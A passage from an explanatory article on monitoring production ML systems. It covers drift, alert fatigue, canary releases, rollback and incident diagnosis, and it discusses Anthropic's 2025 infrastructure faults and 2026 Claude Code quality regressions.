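| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly perfect when the users had changed. After the failed join, it did worse than assuming nothing had happened, because it treated active listeners with a false zero as people about to leave. When both problems occurred at once, neither method did better than assuming nothing had happened.

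Leest and colleagues propose using evidence from the pipeline to separate the two causes. If a join's log shows that half the rows found no match, engineers can blank out the same share of rows in the labelled reference data, reweight for any change in the users, and measure the model's performance on the result. They can then repeat the test without the fault to see how much a repair would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the causes generally improved the estimates. But the approach can only reproduce faults that the pipeline records, and it would still fail if people's reasons for leaving had actually changed.

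### What teams monitor

Focus groups run by Leest and colleagues for a 2025 study suggest that many teams lack those records. The seven sessions included 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams in six sessions tracked statistics on their models' predictions, and teams in five tracked the features the model received. Teams in only four sessions tracked real outcomes such as sales. In two sessions teams had a map of how data flows through the pipeline, in two they measured their source tables, and in one they recorded how fresh their feature tables were. Most could therefore see that inputs had changed, but few had the records needed to tell a broken feed from a change in customers. Seven sessions are too few to show how common these practices are across the industry.

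Two literature reviews are broader. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covers 136 studies, 100 of them formal academic publications, and excludes large language models. Forty-five studies aimed to detect a fall in model performance, but only six aimed to monitor without labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources, of which 57 came from outside academic publishing, including 39 websites of monitoring tools.

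Despite their similar titles, the 2025 and 2026 reviews are separate studies by largely the same team. All six people who wrote the first also worked on the second, with one new colleague. The 2026 review used a new search and different research questions, included language models, and accepted only work with some link to real deployments or practitioners. Because the teams overlap, the reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, and their totals shouldn't be added together. Oddly, the later review does not cite the earlier one, and says that only two previous reviews had combined academic and other literature on the subject.

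The 2026 review found plenty of work on operational performance, drift in features and predictions, and safety. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, and none covered the whole system from data preparation to business results. Nine sources identified telling real drift from noise as a challenge, and 18 offered some way to deal with it. Fifteen identified missing labels as a challenge, and eight addressed it. The most common challenge, identified in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to the component that caused it.

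There is little evidence that these monitoring methods and tools work. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability for Models* described ML monitoring in 2022 as "very much a frontier". Four years later, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 had tested the method or tool offline or in controlled conditions, and nine had evaluated it in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources were tool websites. A vendor's claim that thousands of teams use its product doesn't show that the product finds faults.

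### Alert fatigue

Drift monitors can easily cause alert fatigue, the tendency of engineers to stop responding to alerts after too many false ones. If YarnIt tests 50 features in each of ten regions every day, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will average five false alarms a day. Many of the genuine shifts it detects will be harmless. Fifteen sources in the 2026 review reported badly chosen thresholds or poor alerts as a problem, and Naveed and colleagues concluded that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more work without improving the response. In their 2025 review, only one study had set out to prevent alert fatigue.

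If YarnIt alerts only when a feature fails its test two days in a row, false alarms drop to about one every 20 days, assuming that each day's chance errors are independent, but real problems are detected a day later. A team can also group alerts with a common source, so that a failed join affecting twelve features triggers one message instead of twelve, but this requires the map of data flows that most of the focus groups lacked.

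A more thorough response is to page engineers only when quality falls, and to use drift charts to find the cause. This suits YarnIt, where clicks arrive quickly enough to measure prediction bias every day. An engineer alerted to a drop in quality in Canada can check which Canadian inputs changed, while a rise in wool sales in October doesn't page anyone unless quality also falls.

A bank can't wait months for loans to default before it raises an alarm, so it also needs to page engineers when a metric breaches its action limit, when a feed that supplies an important feature breaks, and perhaps when estimated accuracy falls sharply. Some of these pages will be false alarms, and the bank has to decide how many it will tolerate to avoid months of bad loans.

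## Releasing model changes and responding to quality incidents

An engineer alerted to falling quality will usually ask first what has changed. This is easier to answer if the team releases changes one at a time and in stages. According to O'Reilly's book, a new model carries the same risk as new code, because a faulty model can crash the server that loads it.

### From offline evaluation to rollback

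Suppose YarnIt has trained a new recommendation model. The team first evaluates it offline on stored queries with known answers. This catches a model that does worse on cases the team has thought of, without showing shoppers the results. It can't show how the model will perform on live data or how shoppers will react. To narrow this gap, teams add live failures to their test sets. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) quote an engineer whose team of three reviewed its failed predictions weekly, after which analysts collected more examples of the same kind.

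The next step is a dark launch. The website sends live queries to the new model and logs its answers, but shoppers still see the old model's recommendations. The logs show whether the new model crashes, responds too slowly or lacks some of its inputs, but not whether shoppers would have clicked on its recommendations. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of Shankar and Garcia's study, points out that this rules out dark launches as a test of quality for any product with a feedback loop. A dark launch can still test the quality of a model that forecasts next week's orders, because the orders arrive whether or not anyone sees the forecast.

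In a canary release, a small share of shoppers gets the new model's recommendations. The team can see for the first time how people respond, but only large faults show up quickly. If YarnIt displays 10,000 recommendations a day and 5% come from the new model, those 500 would get 20 clicks at the usual click-through rate of 4%. A worse model with a rate of 3% would get 15, but chance alone often moves the daily count by four or five, so the team would need about six days to detect the difference reliably. Canadian shoppers would see only 50 of the new recommendations a day and click on about two, so a problem confined to Canada could easily go unnoticed.

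If the canary looks healthy, the team gradually expands the release to more users and servers. Expansion reveals faults that depend on scale, such as overloaded machines, and brings in enough traffic to measure small slices. O'Reilly's book recommends watching the freshest and most sensitive metrics during a launch and eventually letting software stop a bad one automatically. Shankar and Garcia found that engineers still checked the figures and moved models between stages by hand, even where retraining was automatic. Launches are too short to reveal feedback loops that build up over months.

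O'Reilly's book calls it dangerous to launch without a plan for rolling back. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that, besides the old model file, a team may have to restore the features, search indices and data transformations that the old model used. If YarnIt's new model describes each yarn with 200 numbers and the old one expects 100, the old model can't use the new index. The paper therefore recommends recording everything a deployed model depends on and rolling it all back together.

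Canaries delay good models as well as bad ones. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for choosing between those three responses on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial. Every retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary. When the penalty for retraining was no higher than for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full set of rules beat retraining on a schedule, retraining at every drift alarm, and doing nothing on only four streams. Even on a stream with corrupted data, which should have favoured rollback, policies that simply retrained did better.

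The result suggests that canaries aren't always worthwhile, but it doesn't justify dropping them for a payment system, because the experiments weighted all errors equally. A fraud model that blocks every payment for an hour does more harm than one that makes the same number of errors spread over a month.

### Keeping old and new data apart

During a canary release, both versions of a system write logs, often to the same place. According to O'Reilly's book, problems become hard to diagnose if an older version reads what a newer one has written.

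Suppose the old version of YarnIt's software records prices in dollars and the new one records them in cents. The old model's nightly training run uses both sets of records, so it counts some $9 skeins as $900 purchases. The old model's recommendations get worse for the 95% of shoppers outside the canary. Engineers compare the two groups, find that the new version does no worse than the old one, and expand the release. If they roll back instead, the wrong prices stay in the logs and go into the next training run.

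During a release, each model version can write to its own table or mark every record with its version number, so that the old training pipeline can ignore the new records until the release is complete. If the release fails, engineers know which records to delete. This separation is useful even when the record format stays the same, because it keeps clicks on a bad model's recommendations out of its replacement's training data.

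### Incidents with no clear beginning

According to O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a later chapter of the same book, ML incidents differ from others mainly because ML systems are closely tied to real-world situations and user behaviour. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021) illustrated this with a real outage that he anonymised and moved to YarnIt.

On an unusually warm spring day, Gabi, an ML engineer, hears from customer support that shoppers have complained for several days about "weird" search results. The finance department says revenue is down. No automated alert has gone off. Gabi finds that the model has trained on new data, its settings haven't changed, and there are no serving errors or training-serving skew. Gabi and a colleague, Imani, then compare 100,000 queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier.

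Queries have changed because shoppers want lighter yarn in the warm weather, but YarnIt's best supplier of it has run out of almost everything. The model can't recommend yarn that the shop doesn't have, so its recommendations look odd, and revenue falls because people can't buy what they want. Rolling back or retraining the model wouldn't fix the shortage.

Gabi had to talk to support, finance, retail managers, SREs and the people who built the model. The investigation also created a privacy problem, because the two engineers read customers' queries without anonymising them first. Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to such data by default and that privacy experts review any emergency access afterwards.

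In Underwood's summary of the talk, even the timeline of the outage is unclear. A team needs that timeline to know which model was the last good one and which data to discard. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia that feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks to arrive, so a fault could be two weeks old before anyone noticed. A team that retrains daily would have released 14 models by then and may have to test several of them to find where the fault began.

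Underwood also concluded that many ML incidents are "detected first in public". *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at Microsoft. Between June 2020 and February 2024, people (including Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers) reported 38.3% of incidents in its generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automated monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for generative AI, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Generative AI incidents took 72% longer to resolve on average. Part of the gap may reflect immaturity, since almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Among the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail, 14.5% involved bad output with no error message, and engineers resolved 15.2% by rolling back.

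When rollback isn't possible, recovery may require retraining. If a broken feed has supplied false data for ten days, YarnIt has to repair the feed, remove or correct ten days of records, train a new model and put it through the release steps. An automatic retraining job can undo this work by training on the bad records again. To prevent this, the rules that Sadeghian and colleagues tested block retraining after a rollback caused by corrupted data, until the data recovers or a time limit expires.

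### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of processor, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took until 18 September to reach every platform.

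The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on the Google processors on 25 August. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it has calculated. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

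Anthropic introduced the third fault on 25 or 26 August (its account gives both dates), when it deployed new code for choosing tokens. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. They removed the workaround in the new code because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It later switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

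Anthropic says it had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and that its engineers had done spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Dilution would also have hidden the routing fault. Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose they lost 10 points on a quality score. The overall average would then fall by

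0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests are affected

0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points when 16% are affected

If 90% of answers are normally acceptable, engineers would have to grade about 1.1 million answers to detect the smaller drop reliably, and about 2,900 to detect the larger one. If they graded only answers from the wrong servers, about 90 would be enough. An evaluation on correctly configured servers would have shown no drop.

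The average also doesn't show how uneven the harm was. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

A canary might not have caught these faults either. A separate, apparently harmless change made the routing fault serious 24 days after it began. The token-selection bug appeared only when the processors handled certain numbers of requests together, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. A small group of servers could run normally for days without triggering it.

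Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on the live production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) and thought the remedies relied too heavily on evaluations. Hearn had a point about the third fault, because a test comparing the approximate method with an exact one across many batch sizes could have found wrong results without having to judge what makes a good answer.

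### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Between March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, an incident that unit tests did not prevent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product rather than to the underlying models.

| Change | Dates | Checks before release | Why the checks didn't prevent harm |
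|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Internal evaluations and testing | They showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
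| Prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations | The evaluations were too narrow |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users could switch back to high, but most did not, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The tests had worked in this case, but Anthropic had misjudged what users would accept.

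The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour, by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. Instead, a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problem because an internal experiment interfered and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

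The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, run a broad set of evaluations on each model at every prompt change, and give its automated code reviewer more context. When engineers gave the reviewer all the relevant code, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will now go through a soak period, in which it runs for a set time before wider release, and then a gradual rollout.

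These remedies suit some faults better than others. A soak period could have exposed the session bug if it had lasted long enough for people to leave sessions idle and come back, and if the testers had used the public version. It wouldn't have helped much with the prompt, which had already passed weeks of testing against evaluations that couldn't detect the damage. The broader evaluations address that problem directly.

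### Finding the cause took longer than fixing it

In both incidents, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026, soon after the first change to Claude Code. The delay was longer in 2025, when Anthropic opened its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began. The log listed two issues as resolved on 9 September, but three days later Anthropic found that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

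Both incidents were hard to diagnose because several faults affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague general decline. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers also had to work across three kinds of hardware, and privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. They didn't immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. In 2026 the main obstacle was the difference between the version staff used and the one customers had.

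Anthropic's repairs were simple by comparison. It reversed changes or corrected code and did not have to retrain a model. This fits the finding from Google's outage study that most failures in ML systems have ordinary causes.

Both accounts come from the company that made the mistakes, and outsiders can check only parts of them. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand and never intentionally degrades its models. The change in reasoning effort did not alter the models, but Anthropic knowingly gave users slightly worse answers in exchange for speed and lower usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that cost rather than delay was the real reason for clearing old reasoning. Anthropic's account mentions both delay and the cost to users, but it does not show how much the company's own costs mattered.

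Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, provides some independent evidence of the symptoms. Laurenzo found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, with less reasoning. InfoQ considered this a close match for the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the analysis. Session records are better evidence than a general impression that the model has become less intelligent, but they can't separate three overlapping causes on their own.

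Users correctly reported that quality had declined, but they often misidentified the cause. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, people speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Complaints also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Underwood said that Anthropic had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August, so some users were probably unhappy before the worst faults appeared.

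A team that records which version, model and type of server each user had can compare complaint rates between groups. Suppose 10% of users have a new version and send 20% of the complaints. Total complaints have risen by only an eighth, which could be normal variation, but people with the new version are complaining 2.25 times as often as everyone else. Bad publicity would affect both groups, so it is less likely to explain the difference. The comparison only works while some users still have the old version, which is another reason to expand a release slowly.
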